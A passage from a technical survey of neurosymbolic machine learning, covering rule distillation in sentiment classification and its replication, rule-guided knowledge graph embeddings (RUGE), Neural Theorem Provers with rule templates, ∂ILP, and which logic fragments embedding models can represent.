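Dividing by their sum gives 0.20 for positive and 0.80 for negative, so the teacher reverses the network's prediction. Clause B can change the odds by a factor of at most e³, or about 20, so the teacher does not reverse a very confident prediction for the whole sentence. On sentences without "but", the teacher and student make the same predictions.

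### How the network learns from the teacher

The student's loss combines the true label with the teacher's prediction:

$$(1-\pi)\,\ell(\text{true label},\,p)+\pi\,\ell(q,\,p).$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\pi$ is the weight on imitating the teacher. At each training step, the method computes $q$ from the current network and treats it as a fixed target. Because the teacher only corrects the network's own predictions, which are poor early in training, $\pi$ starts near zero. In the sentiment experiment, $\pi$ reaches 0.40 after ten passes through the data and 0.64 after twenty.

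A penalty such as semantic loss sends gradients through the rule to every prediction in it. If a penalty punished disagreement between the predictions for the sentence and for clause B, the network could reduce it by rating "the plot is dull" more positively. Distillation prevents this because the clause's prediction enters the teacher as a fixed number, and only the prediction for the whole sentence has a target. Distillation also uses only the values of the truth function, so its slopes have no effect.

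However, the teacher adds little when every example already has a correct label. If the example sentence has the label "negative" and $\pi$ is 0.5, the combined loss has the same gradient as training towards a 0.10 probability of "positive", halfway between the label's 0 and the teacher's 0.20. Training on the label alone would push the prediction more strongly towards "negative". For an unlabelled sentence, the teacher's 0.20 would be the only training signal.

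Training produces two classifiers, a student that makes predictions without the rule and a teacher that still applies it to each new sentence. Applying the rule requires finding clause B and running the network on it separately. Better results from the teacher are therefore not evidence that the network has learned the rule.

### The "A but B" experiment

The main dataset, SST2, has 6,920 training sentences and 1,821 test sentences from film reviews. Hu and colleagues also trained on labelled phrases from the training sentences. The network was a small convolutional model, which detects patterns in short runs of words. It started from word2vec vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence.

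The plain network classified 87.2% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 88.8% for the student and 89.3% for the teacher. Other ways of using the same rule helped less. Accuracy was 87.3% when the network read only the clause after "but", 87.5% when training penalised disagreement between that clause and the whole sentence, and 87.9% when the teacher's formula corrected an ordinary network after training.

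The gains were smaller on two other datasets. On 10,662 sentences from film reviews, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 81.6% for the student and 81.7% for the teacher. On 3,775 product reviews, it rose from 84.3% to 85.0% for the student and 85.3% for the teacher. The teacher's lead on SST2 was largest, at 2.6 points, when the network was trained on 5% of the training sentences.

### The same experiment over 100 random seeds

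The student's gain on SST2 amounts to about 29 test sentences. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, tested whether chance could explain a difference of that size. They trained the plain network 100 times on whole sentences, changing only the random seed, and its accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 87.2%. They then ran the original code for each version of the method with 100 seeds:

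| Version | Originally reported | Average of 100 runs | Average on "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.2% | 87.7% | 80.3% |
| Student | 88.8% | 88.0% | 82.2% |
| Plain network, corrected at test time | 87.9% | 88.7% | 89.6% |
| Teacher (student, corrected at test time) | 89.3% | 88.8% | 89.1% |

The benefit of distillation shrank from 1.6 points to 0.3. Correcting an ordinary network at test time gained 1.1 points, and distilling the rule first added almost nothing. About 11.5% of the test sentences have the "A but B" form, so the 9.3-point improvement on them accounts for the whole 1.1-point gain from correction. In further runs without the phrase labels, correction gave a statistically significant improvement but distillation did not.

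Krishna and colleagues also measured how far the networks' predictions on "A but B" sentences were from their rule-corrected versions. The average KL divergence was 0.27 for the plain network and 0.26 for the student, so distillation had barely moved the predictions towards the rule. Of the original result, only the benefit of applying the rule at test time held up.

Even that value depends on the word vectors. Krishna and colleagues replaced word2vec with ELMo, a language model trained on millions of sentences, which gives each word a vector that depends on its context. These runs used only sentence labels:

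| Version | All test sentences | "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 86.0% | 78.7% |
| word2vec, corrected at test time | 86.5% | 83.4% |
| ELMo | 88.9% | 86.5% |
| ELMo, corrected at test time | 89.0% | 87.2% |

With ELMo, the correction no longer made a significant difference, and the KL divergence fell to 0.13. Krishna and colleagues conclude that ELMo learns the rule implicitly. The comparison is uneven because ELMo brings in knowledge from a great deal of extra text, but it suggests that a rule this simple adds little once the vectors reflect context.

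The rule is also less reliable than it looks. Nine people rated each "A but B" sentence in the test set, and many sentences were ambiguous. The benefit of correction shrank as Krishna and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences, and correction lowered average accuracy on those with the clearest ratings.

### Did later work change the picture?

Distillation did not improve accuracy on sentiment data with reliable labels. *PERCY* (Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly, 2023) compared 40 classifiers on sentences with "but", "yet", "though" or "while". On the SST2 sentences, distillation lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network from 75.4% to 74.3% with word2vec vectors, and from 82.6% to 82.4% with vectors from BERT, a later language model. *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (2020) reports that distilling the "but" rule lowered performance on the product reviews,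 where Hu and colleagues had found a gain.

Gupta and colleagues also used explanation tools to estimate how much each word contributed to a classifier's decision. No classifier got more than 25% of the test sentences right while relying mainly on the clause that the rule selects. This measure is strict, though, because when both clauses are negative, a classifier that relies on the other clause fails the test without violating the rule.

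Distillation can help more when labels are unreliable. *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (2023) applies the "but" rule to film reviews with conflicting labels from 203 online workers. Averaged over 50 runs, accuracy was 78.5% without the rule, 78.9% for the student and 79.2% for the teacher. The student still reached 78.8% when the rule used "however", a weaker sign of a change in sentiment, in place of "but". The content of the "but" rule can therefore explain very little of the student's gain.

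The rules helped more in named entity recognition, where a network labels each word as part of a person's name, a place name and so on. The rules specified which labels can follow which. With crowd labels, F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 60.1 to 62.7 for the student and 64.1 for the teacher. With deliberately unrealistic rules, F1 fell to 50.7 for the student and 1.2 for the teacher. The student also learns from the labels, which protects it from the worst effects of a bad rule. Hu and colleagues had tried similar rules with reliable labels, and F1 rose from 89.6 to only 89.8 for the student and to 91.1 for the teacher.

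Imitation succeeded most clearly on a task where the network had no labels. *Parallel Neurosymbolic Integration with Concordia* (Feldstein, Jurčius and Tsamoura, 2023) uses a separate probabilistic logic model as the teacher. On entity linking, which matches names in text to database entries, the rules alone were right 74.7% of the time. A network trained only to imitate them on unlabelled text reached 75.8%, while the same kind of network trained on a small labelled set reached 58.5%.

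Concordia also accepts rules that the original method cannot express, such as "if two items are similar and a user likes one, the user will like the other", where one predicted rating depends on another. When labels are available, Concordia keeps the logic model at test time and trains a small network to set the logic model's weight for each input. This raised average accuracy in recognising group activities in video from 89.7% to 92.8% with all the training data and from 71.1% to 75.2% with half of it. Those figures are for the combined system, so they don't measure how much the neural network itself learned from the logic model.

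### RUGE: soft labels for missing facts

In knowledge base completion, most candidate facts have no label, so a teacher is more useful. Guo and colleagues' RUGE (Rule-Guided Embedding) uses rules to give soft labels to facts missing from the knowledge base. It grounds a rule only where the training data contain every fact in the body but not the head. A rule engine that adds inferred facts before training would add these same heads in its first round as certainly true, whereas RUGE gives each one a value between 0 and 1 and revises it throughout training.

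The embedding model is ComplEx, with a sigmoid that turns its scores into truth values. Training alternates between two steps:

1. RUGE computes a soft label for each missing fact from the current vectors and the rules.
2. Gradient descent updates the vectors to fit the recorded facts, randomly corrupted false facts and the soft labels.

As in the method of Hu and colleagues, the soft label stays close to the model's prediction while making the rules truer. RUGE measures closeness by squared distance, which gives the formula

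$$s=\phi(\text{head})+C\sum_g \lambda_g\,\phi(\text{body}_g),$$

cut off at 1. Here $\phi$ is the model's current truth value, the sum covers every grounding $g$ that implies the fact, and $\lambda_g$ is the confidence of its rule. For a body with two atoms, $\phi(\text{body}_g)$ is the product of their truth values.

Suppose the rule that people born in a country have its nationality has a confidence of 0.9. The model gives 0.95 to the recorded fact that Emmanuel Macron was born in France and 0.40 to the missing fact that he has French nationality. Guo and colleagues chose $C=0.01$ by tuning, so the soft label is 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.409. The rules therefore raise predictions through many small increases rather than one large correction. A soft label is never lower than the model's prediction, and the rule never lowers the score of its body, so RUGE avoids satisfying a rule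 by making its body false.

Guo and colleagues mined the rules from the training facts with AMIE+, which makes this another test of injection rather than of outside knowledge. They kept rules with a confidence of at least 0.8, which left 454 for FB15K and 16 for YAGO37, a sample of the YAGO knowledge base with 123,189 entities. KALE used the same ground rules:

| MRR | FB15K | YAGO37 |
|---|---|---|
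| TransE | 0.400 | 0.303 |
| KALE (TransE with rules) | 0.523 | 0.321 |
| ComplEx | 0.690 | 0.417 |
| RUGE (ComplEx with rules) | 0.768 | 0.431 |

On FB15K, RUGE also raised HITS@1 from 59.8% to 70.3%. Guo and colleagues attribute its advantage over KALE largely to the repeated exchange between rules and embeddings. But KALE builds on a weaker model, and on both datasets it improved on that model by more than RUGE improved on ComplEx. The comparison would have been fairer if it had included a version of ComplEx with the inferred facts added once to its training data.

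The results support using imperfect rules. RUGE beat ComplEx on FB15K with any minimum rule confidence from 0.35 to 0.9, and did best at 0.8. A higher threshold left too few rules, while a lower one admitted too many unreliable ones. The average training iteration on FB15K took modestly longer, rising from 11.4 to 14.1 seconds.

Methods without soft labels can achieve gains of this size. The vector constraints of Ding and colleagues gave a higher MRR on FB15K (0.803). *RulE* (2022), which learns an embedding for each rule, improved on RUGE's MRR by 2% on the same dataset but did not beat Ding's method.

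## Rule templates and differentiable proof search

RUGE and the other methods described so far take complete rules as input. With a rule template, a person fixes only the shape of the rule, and training fills in the relations. The best-known system of this kind is the Neural Theorem Prover, which Rocktäschel and Riedel introduced in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2017).

### What a template fixes and what it leaves open

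One of their templates is

- 20 copies of #1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #3(Z, Y)

The symbol ":-" means "if", so the head comes first. The template fixes the number of atoms in the body and the pattern of the variables, which here form a chain from X through Z to Y. Each numbered slot in each copy gets its own vector, initialised randomly in the same space as the vectors of the known relations. The vectors in one copy might end up near those of grandparentOf, parentOf and parentOf, and the vectors in another near those of uncleOf, brotherOf and parentOf.

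Writing a complete rule takes much more knowledge than writing a template. UMLS, a medical knowledge base used in the experiments below, has 49 relations, so there are 49³ = 117,649 ways to fill the template's three slots. Someone who writes a complete rule picks one of these, while someone who writes the template assumes only that a few of them are worth finding.

Using the same number twice in the body is a stronger assumption. In #1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #2(Z, Y), both body atoms share one vector, which leaves 2,401 possible rules. These include the grandparent rule and transitivity ("a part of a part is a part"), but not the uncle rule, whose body needs two different relations. The template #1(X, Y) :- #1(Y, X) leaves open only which relations are symmetric. If a rule's shape matches none of the templates, no copy of a template can express it directly, even if the data clearly support it.

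### Proving a query with vectors

The Neural Theorem Prover works backwards from a query, as Prolog does. Prolog matches only identical symbols, but the Neural Theorem Prover gives any two symbols with vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ a similarity of $e^{-\lVert \mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\rVert}$, which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. Variables stay symbolic. A variable matches anything with a score of 1 and then stands for whatever it matched.

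Suppose the knowledge base contains fatherOf(Abe, Homer) and parentOf(Homer, Bart), and a person has added the rule grandfatherOf(X, Y) :- fatherOf(X, Z), parentOf(Z, Y). The query is grandpaOf(Abe, Bart). Prolog fails, because no fact or rule contains grandpaOf. If the vectors of grandpaOf and grandfatherOf are 0.1 apart, the Neural Theorem Prover can continue:

1. It matches the query with the head of the rule. X becomes Abe, Y becomes Bart, and the similarity of the two relations is e^(−0.1) = 0.90.
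2. The first body atom is now fatherOf(Abe, Z). It matches the recorded fact with a similarity of 1, and Z becomes Homer.
3. The second body atom is now parentOf(Homer, Bart), which is also a recorded fact, so the similarity is again 1.

A proof scores as much as its weakest match, here 0.90. There are other proofs, because any two symbols match to some degree. For example, the prover can match the query directly with fatherOf(Abe, Homer). If grandpaOf and fatherOf are 1.0 apart, and Bart and Homer are 1.2 apart, the similarities are 0.37 and 0.30, so this proof scores 0.30. The query gets the score of its best proof:

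$$\text{score} = \max_{\text{proofs}}\;\min_{\text{matches}}\; e^{-\lVert \mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\rVert}.$$

A hand-written rule for grandfatherOf also applies to queries about grandpaOf, or any other relation with a nearby vector. In differentiable proof search, the rule remains part of the model and can contribute to every prediction, whereas rule injection changes the vectors and then discards the rule. Proofs use copies of a template in the same way, with learned vectors in place of named relations.

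During training, the prover tries to prove each known fact from the others, ignoring the fact itself because it would give a trivial proof with a score of 1. The loss is −log(score) for a known fact and −log(1 − score) for a corrupted one. Because the score is an exponential of a distance, the loss for a known fact is the distance between the two symbols in the weakest match of the best proof. Gradient descent on this loss moves only those two symbols' vectors, pulling them together. If grandpaOf(Abe, Bart) were a training fact, its loss would move only the vectors of grandpaOf and grandfatherOf.

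To turn a trained template into a readable rule, a person replaces each slot's vector with the nearest known relation. Rocktäschel and Riedel define the rule's confidence as the lowest similarity between any slot's vector and the relation that replaces it. No proof that uses the rule can score higher than this confidence. Confidence measures how close the vectors are to known relations, not how often the rule is right.

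### The Countries experiments

The Countries dataset records where 244 countries lie and which ones are neighbours, using two relations, locatedIn and neighborOf. It also contains 23 subregions, such as Western Europe, and five regions, such as Europe. The model has to find the region of each of 20 test countries. There are three versions of the task, and each removes more facts than the one before:

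- **S1** removes the regions of the test countries but keeps their subregions. The rule locatedIn(X, Y) :- locatedIn(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y) recovers the answers.
- **S2** also removes their subregions, so the model has to use their neighbours: locatedIn(X, Y) :- neighborOf(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y). This rule has exceptions, because neighbouring countries can lie in different regions.
- **S3** also removes the regions of training countries that border a test country or a country in the development set. The model can use neighbours of neighbours: locatedIn(X, Y) :- neighborOf(X, Z), neighborOf(Z, W), locatedIn(W, Y).

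Rocktäschel and Riedel used these templates, with three copies of each:

| Template | Tasks |
|---|---|
| #1(X, Y) :- #1(Y, X) | S1, S2, S3 |
| #1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #2(Z, Y) | S1, S2, S3 |
| #1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #3(Z, Y) | S2, S3 |
| #1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #3(Z, W), #4(W, Y) | S3 |

Each task comes with a template that has the same shape as its rule. With two relations, there are 4 ways to fill the template for S1, 8 for S2 and 16 for S3, so the template supplies most of the rule's content. For S3, a person specified a three-step chain, and training had to find which relation belongs at each step. The prover could not have built that chain by using the S2 rule twice. Under the paper's definition of proof depth, the limit of 2 in these experiments allows only one rule per proof, and the atoms in that rule's body must then match facts.

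The results below are AUC-PR multiplied by 100, with the mean and standard deviation over ten runs:

| Task | ComplEx | Prover | Prover with ComplEx loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 99.37 ± 0.4 | 90.83 ± 15.4 | 100.00 ± 0.0 |
| S2 | 87.95 ± 2.8 | 87.40 ± 11.7 | 93.04 ± 0.4 |
| S3 | 48.44 ± 6.3 | 56.68 ± 17.6 | 77.26 ± 17.0 |

The plain prover scored lower than ComplEx on S1 and S2, and its results varied widely. On S1, one rule is enough for a perfect score, so some of the ten runs cannot have made full use of it.

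The last column shows a version that trains the same vectors on a ComplEx loss as well, but uses only the prover at test time. Rocktäschel and Riedel added this loss because random vectors make every match unreliable at first, and each fact gives a gradient to only one proof. The combined version beat ComplEx significantly on all three tasks. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, asked how much the prover's own learning contributed to these results. On S3, the combined version scored 29 points more than ComplEx, which had no templates or proof search, and 21 points more than the prover without the ComplEx loss. These scores only partly answer the question, because the paper does not test a prover running on fixed ComplEx vectors, which would have isolated the effect of the prover's own learning.

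### Kinship, Nations and UMLS

The other three datasets have many more relations. Kinship has 26 kinship terms used among 104 members of the Alyawarra people of central Australia. Nations has 56 relations between 14 countries, and UMLS has its 49 relations between 135 biomedical concepts. All three used the same templates, with 20 copies of each:

- #1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Y)
- #1(X, Y) :- #2(Y, X)
- #1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #3(Z, Y)

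These templates give away much less than those for Countries, because they cover common patterns and leave thousands of ways to fill the chain.

*Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2020), whose authors include Rocktäschel and Riedel, reports that an incorrect evaluation function had inflated the published scores, and recalculates the results of the plain prover. The last column below contains the corrected scores. The Countries results did not change.

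| Dataset and metric | ComplEx | Prover | Prover with ComplEx loss | Prover, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship, MRR | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Kinship, HITS@1 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Kinship, HITS@3 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Kinship, HITS@10 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Nations, MRR | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Nations, HITS@1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Nations, HITS@3 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
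| Nations, HITS@10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| UMLS, MRR | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| UMLS, HITS@1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| UMLS, HITS@3 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| UMLS, HITS@10 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Rocktäschel and Riedel concluded that their model beat ComplEx on three of the four knowledge bases. This is generous even by the original scores. The combined version was clearly ahead on UMLS, but it led only on HITS@3 on Nations and only on HITS@1 on Kinship. They gave no spreads for these datasets. The corrected comparison has no new scores for ComplEx or the combined version, so it is unclear whether the lead on UMLS would hold.

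Later results on Kinship and UMLS favour embeddings. *Rule Induction in Knowledge Graphs Using Linear Programming* (2021) lists an MRR of 0.889 on Kinship and 0.962 on UMLS for ComplEx-N3, a version of ComplEx with a different regulariser. The best of the five rule learners in the same table reached 0.746 on Kinship and 0.940 on UMLS.

People can read the rules the prover has learned, which is an advantage. On UMLS, for example, it learned that "isa" is transitive, with a confidence of 0.77, and that "interacts with" is transitive, with a confidence of 0.88. The second rule may fit the recorded facts well, but two substances that each interact with a third need not interact with each other.

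### Does the prover find the right rule?

On real data, nobody has a full list of the true rules to compare with the learned ones. In *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, de Jong and Sha (2019) therefore created artificial datasets with a known rule. Each dataset had five relations with random facts and one rule without exceptions, such as "if P₁(x) and P₂(x), then P₀(x)". They gave the prover three copies of the correct template and trained it 50 times.

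Recall is the share of runs in which at least one copy decoded to the true rule. ROC-AUC is the chance that the prover scores a true fact above a false one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns are for a modified prover, explained below.

| Atoms in the body | Recall | ROC-AUC | Recall, modified | ROC-AUC, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
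| 3 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

When the rule had two or three atoms in its body, the original prover almost never found it, even when given the right template. Its predictions were still much better than chance, so good predictions are weak evidence that a prover has learned the right rule.

De Jong and Sha use the rule "anyone who has a brother has a sibling" to explain how a prover can fail to learn a rule from a template. The prover can prove hasSibling(Emily) from hasBrother(Emily) through a copy of the template, or it can match the two relations directly because their vectors are similar. Only the proof with the higher score gets a gradient, which raises its score further. If the direct match starts with the higher score, the template copy never learns anything.

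Two further tests support this explanation. De Jong and Sha took the copy that started closest to the true rule and moved its vectors halfway to the correct relations before training. Recall for rules with two body atoms rose from 0.00 to 0.90. Adding more random copies helped much less, with recall still only 0.06 at 50 copies. The wide spread of results on Countries fits the same pattern, in which a run either finds the rule or misses it.

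For each kind of proof, such as a direct match or the use of a particular template, the modified prover sends gradients to the two highest-scoring proofs (three for the rules with three body atoms). This largely solved the problem for a single rule, but recall fell to 0.47 when the data contained two rules with two body atoms each. None of these tests used a chain with an intermediate entity such as Z, which adds another choice to every proof.

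### The cost of searching for proofs

Training on more proofs helps the prover learn, but even generating them takes a lot of computation. Rocktäschel and Riedel describe a knowledge base with 1,000 facts and a template with two atoms in the body. The first atom matches every fact to some degree, which gives 1,000 candidates for Z. For each candidate, the second atom also matches all 1,000 facts. One query therefore has a million candidate proofs per copy of the template, and only one of them gets a gradient. A third body atom would make it a billion. Prolog avoids this because it abandons a proof at the first mismatch.

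Their own shortcut was to keep only the K best matches for the first atom. This makes the gradients approximate, but de Jong and Sha found that setting K to 10 or 20 gave nearly the same results as no limit.

Minervini and colleagues' greedy prover uses nearest-neighbour search to find the best-matching fact without scoring every fact. This works because similarity always falls with distance, so the best match is the fact with the nearest vector. The prover also considers only the rules whose heads are closest to the current goal, so it may miss the best proof if that proof starts with a rule that looks unpromising at first. In one version, each template slot is a weighted mix of the known relation vectors, so training learns the weights instead of a free vector.

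Despite these shortcuts, the greedy prover was more accurate than the original. With weighted slots, it scored 91.27 ± 4.02 on Countries S3, and its MRR was 0.759 on Kinship, 0.645 on Nations and 0.857 on UMLS. Some of the decoded rules are odd, though. Under the rule listed for S2, X borders Y if X borders a country located in Y, so France would border Europe.

The greedy prover is fast enough for FB122, the Freebase sample from the adversarial training experiments. There it had to learn rules from the data, while the adversarial method received them ready-made:

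| MRR on FB122 | ComplEx | ComplEx with given rules | Greedy prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow from the rules | 0.887 | 0.984 | 0.977 |
| Other facts | 0.329 | 0.338 | 0.313 |
| All | 0.641 | 0.698 | 0.678 |

On facts that follow from the rules, learning from templates gave most of the benefit of complete rules. Learning this way requires enough examples of each rule in the training facts, so we can infer little from this result about relations with few or no facts. On the other facts, the greedy prover did worse than plain ComplEx, with a HITS@10 of 41.2% compared with 46.2%.

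The greedy prover can also use text. Minervini and colleagues treated phrases such as "is a neighbouring state to" as relations and computed each phrase's vector by averaging its word vectors. The prover then learned rules that connect these phrases to neighborOf and locatedIn.

### Generating rules for each goal

The conditional prover does not store a long list of rules. Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, instead generate a few rules from the relation in the current goal. In the simplest version, if the goal's relation has the vector $\mathbf{g}$, each slot gets a vector of the form

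$$\mathbf{W}_i\,\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{W}_i$ is a learned matrix for that slot and $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned vector. The same matrices can produce the grandparent rule for the goal grandparentOf and the uncle rule for uncleOf. The positions of X, Y and Z remain fixed, so a person still decides the shape of the rules. On Nations, the conditional prover generated two rules for each goal, whereas the original prover had to try all sixty. Its MRR there was 0.709 ± 0.03, better than the greedy prover's. On Kinship (0.764) and UMLS (0.852), the two were about equal.

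The main test used CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships. Each puzzle gives the model a graph of relatives, and the model must work out how two of them are related. The training graphs had two or three links, and the test graphs had up to ten. Most of the other neural networks did well on slightly longer chains, but their accuracy fell quickly as the chains grew further. The conditional prover did better, though one of the baselines, an LSTM (a network that reads the links in sequence), came unexpectedly close. Family relationships suit the template very well because a model can reduce a long chain by repeatedly combining two links into one.

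The greedy prover had trouble even with the training puzzles. On graphs with two to four links, the conditional prover with five rule generators reached nearly perfect training accuracy in fewer than 300 steps. The greedy prover, with 32 rules, never reached that accuracy, even after careful tuning. Minervini and colleagues suggest that keeping only the closest rules makes gradient descent harder, much as training only the best proof did in de Jong and Sha's tests.

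### Templates in differentiable inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming is the older field of learning logical rules from examples. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) introduced ∂ILP, a version that learns by gradient descent. Its rule templates are looser than those of the Neural Theorem Prover, specifying only how many extra variables the body may contain and whether it may use invented relations. The program generates every rule with two body atoms that fits the template, apart from useless ones such as duplicates, and learns during training how much weight to give them.

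| | Complete rule | Neural Theorem Prover | ∂ILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | chosen by a person | learned | learned |
| Arrangement of variables | chosen by a person | chosen by a person | learned |
| Number of extra variables | chosen by a person | chosen by a person | chosen by a person |
| Atoms in the body | chosen by a person | chosen by a person | always two |

Invented relations let ∂ILP build a definition in steps. To learn which numbers are even, it starts with zero and the relation succ, which links each number to the next. A useful intermediate step is succ2(X, Y) :- succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y), which means Y is two more than X. The person who writes the template allows for one extra relation between two numbers, and ∂ILP learns this definition for it during training.

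∂ILP works forwards from the known facts. At each step, it applies all the generated rules and takes a weighted average of their conclusions, so many rules can receive a gradient at once. Evans and Grefenstette first combined new conclusions with old ones by taking the maximum, but found that this hurt the flow of gradients, so they switched to x + y − xy, the formula that Rocktäschel's rule loss uses for "or". The system still performed reasonably well with up to 20% of the training examples mislabelled.

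The main drawback of ∂ILP is its memory use, because it defines each relation by two rules and learns a weight for every possible pair. If two templates generate 100 rules each, one relation needs 10,000 weights. Giving each rule its own weight takes less memory but worked much less well. ∂ILP also has no vectors for its symbols, so a rule about grandfatherOf does not help with grandpaOf.

A person does not always have to supply the template. Evans and Grefenstette describe a search that starts with simple templates and moves on to larger ones, which replaces human knowledge with more computation.

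### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still looking for ways to consider many proofs without losing the gradient. *SoftReason* (2026) applies rules to information from images. It takes weighted mixtures of the possible body relations and intermediate entities, so the gradient of the loss reaches every choice. It clearly outperformed earlier methods on KVQA, a dataset of questions about images that require background knowledge, when the system had to identify the entities itself.

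*Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) states that ∂ILP cannot exactly reproduce the inferences of a program outside its template class. The paper proposes replacing it with a single differentiable operator that performs the whole computation, and gives a theorem about which programs that operator can represent. Such a theorem guarantees that suitable parameters exist, but de Jong and Sha's results show that gradient descent may fail to find a rule even when the model can represent it.

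*Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (2025) limits the width and depth of backward chaining. The search can keep a proof that includes an unrecorded fact and use the model's score for that fact. Apart from speed, the paper argues for limiting the search because extra groundings may harm generalisation. When a graph neural network processes the ground rules, a known upper bound on its capacity to fit arbitrary data grows with the square of the number of nodes. However, an upper bound alone does not prove that extra groundings harm generalisation.

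The Neural Theorem Prover itself is still in use. *AGEL-Comp* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) uses one to check plans written by a language model. Shahid and Rothe describe the prover as computationally intensive and say it guarantees a plan's validity relative to what the agent has learned about its world. That guarantee seems too strong for a prover that matches symbols by similarity, because a proof can score highly even if it treats two different actions as the same.

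## Which fragments of first-order logic can be supported

A theorem prover keeps its rules as separate statements and applies them at prediction time. Methods that store rules in vectors have three limits on the rules they can support, and a rule can meet one but not another.

The loosest limit on which rules a model can support is what its loss can express. Rocktäschel's rule loss covers function-free first-order rules, and Logic Tensor Networks add function symbols and "there exists". But a loss only pushes the vectors towards satisfying a rule. The model's geometry, meaning how it turns vectors into scores, determines whether any vectors can satisfy the rule for all entities without also making unwanted rules true. Even if such vectors exist, finding or checking them may take too much computation.

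The table below compares the methods on single rules. "Guaranteed" means meeting a condition on the relations' parameters makes the rule hold for every permitted entity vector. "Encouraged" means the loss pushes towards the rule at the points it checks. "Unsupported" means the published method offers neither. The last six rows are region-based embeddings, which represent each relation as a region of vector space. "Convex regions" is a theoretical model, and the five below it are trainable systems.

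| Method | One condition | Two conditions on one pair | Chain or transitivity | Exclusion | "There exists" | Function symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded rule loss | encouraged | encouraged | encouraged | encouraged | unsupported | unsupported |
| Logic Tensor Networks | encouraged | encouraged | encouraged | encouraged | encouraged | encouraged |
| RUGE | encouraged | encouraged | encouraged | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
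| Lifted injection | guaranteed | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| Adversarial sets | guaranteed in DistMult and ComplEx | encouraged | encouraged | encouraged (untested) | unsupported | unsupported |
| SimplE⁺ | guaranteed | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| Convex regions | guaranteed | guaranteed | guaranteed | guaranteed | guaranteed | unsupported |
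| BoxE | guaranteed | guaranteed | unsupported | guaranteed | unsupported | unsupported |
| ExpressivE | guaranteed | guaranteed | guaranteed | guaranteed | unsupported | unsupported |
| Octagon embeddings | guaranteed | guaranteed | guaranteed | guaranteed | unsupported | unsupported |
| RESHUFFLE | guaranteed | guaranteed | guaranteed | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| BoxLitE | guaranteed | unsupported | unsupported | guaranteed for classes | guaranteed | unsupported |

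"Exclusion" here means negation, as in the constraint that nobody is both the father and the mother of the same child. A model that can represent each of several rules alone may be unable to represent all of them together.

### A rule as one region inside another

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert give each relation a threshold and accept a fact if its score reaches that threshold. They concatenate the vectors of the two entities, written $\mathbf{a}\oplus\mathbf{b}$, so a pair of entities with $n$ coordinates each becomes a point in $2n$ dimensions. A relation's region is the set of points whose scores reach its threshold.

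In this picture, rules become statements about regions:

- "Fathers are parents" holds if the region of fatherOf lies inside the region of parentOf.
- "Nobody is both father and mother of the same child" holds if the two regions do not overlap.
- The grandparent rule holds if, whenever $\mathbf{x}\oplus\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}\oplus\mathbf{y}$ are in the parentOf region, $\mathbf{x}\oplus\mathbf{y}$ is in the grandparentOf region.

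These conditions cover every possible vector, including those that belong to no known entity, so the rules should still hold if a system later computes a vector for a newborn such as Maggie from a text description. For a rule with "there exists" in its head, every point in the body's region needs some vector that completes the head, which need not belong to a known entity.

### Bilinear models: one relation must be a multiple of the other

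A bilinear model scores a fact as $\mathbf{a}^\top M_r\,\mathbf{b}$, where $M_r$ is a matrix for the relation. DistMult is the case where $M_r$ has the relation's vector on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ComplEx uses another restricted kind of matrix. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert prove that such models can hardly represent even the simplest rules. Suppose that r implies s for all vectors:

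$$\mathbf{a}^\top M_r\,\mathbf{b}\ge\lambda_r \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{a}^\top M_s\,\mathbf{b}\ge\lambda_s \quad\text{for all } \mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}.$$

Then $M_r=\alpha M_s$ for some number $\alpha\ge 0$. (The proof tacitly assumes that $M_s$ is not zero everywhere.)

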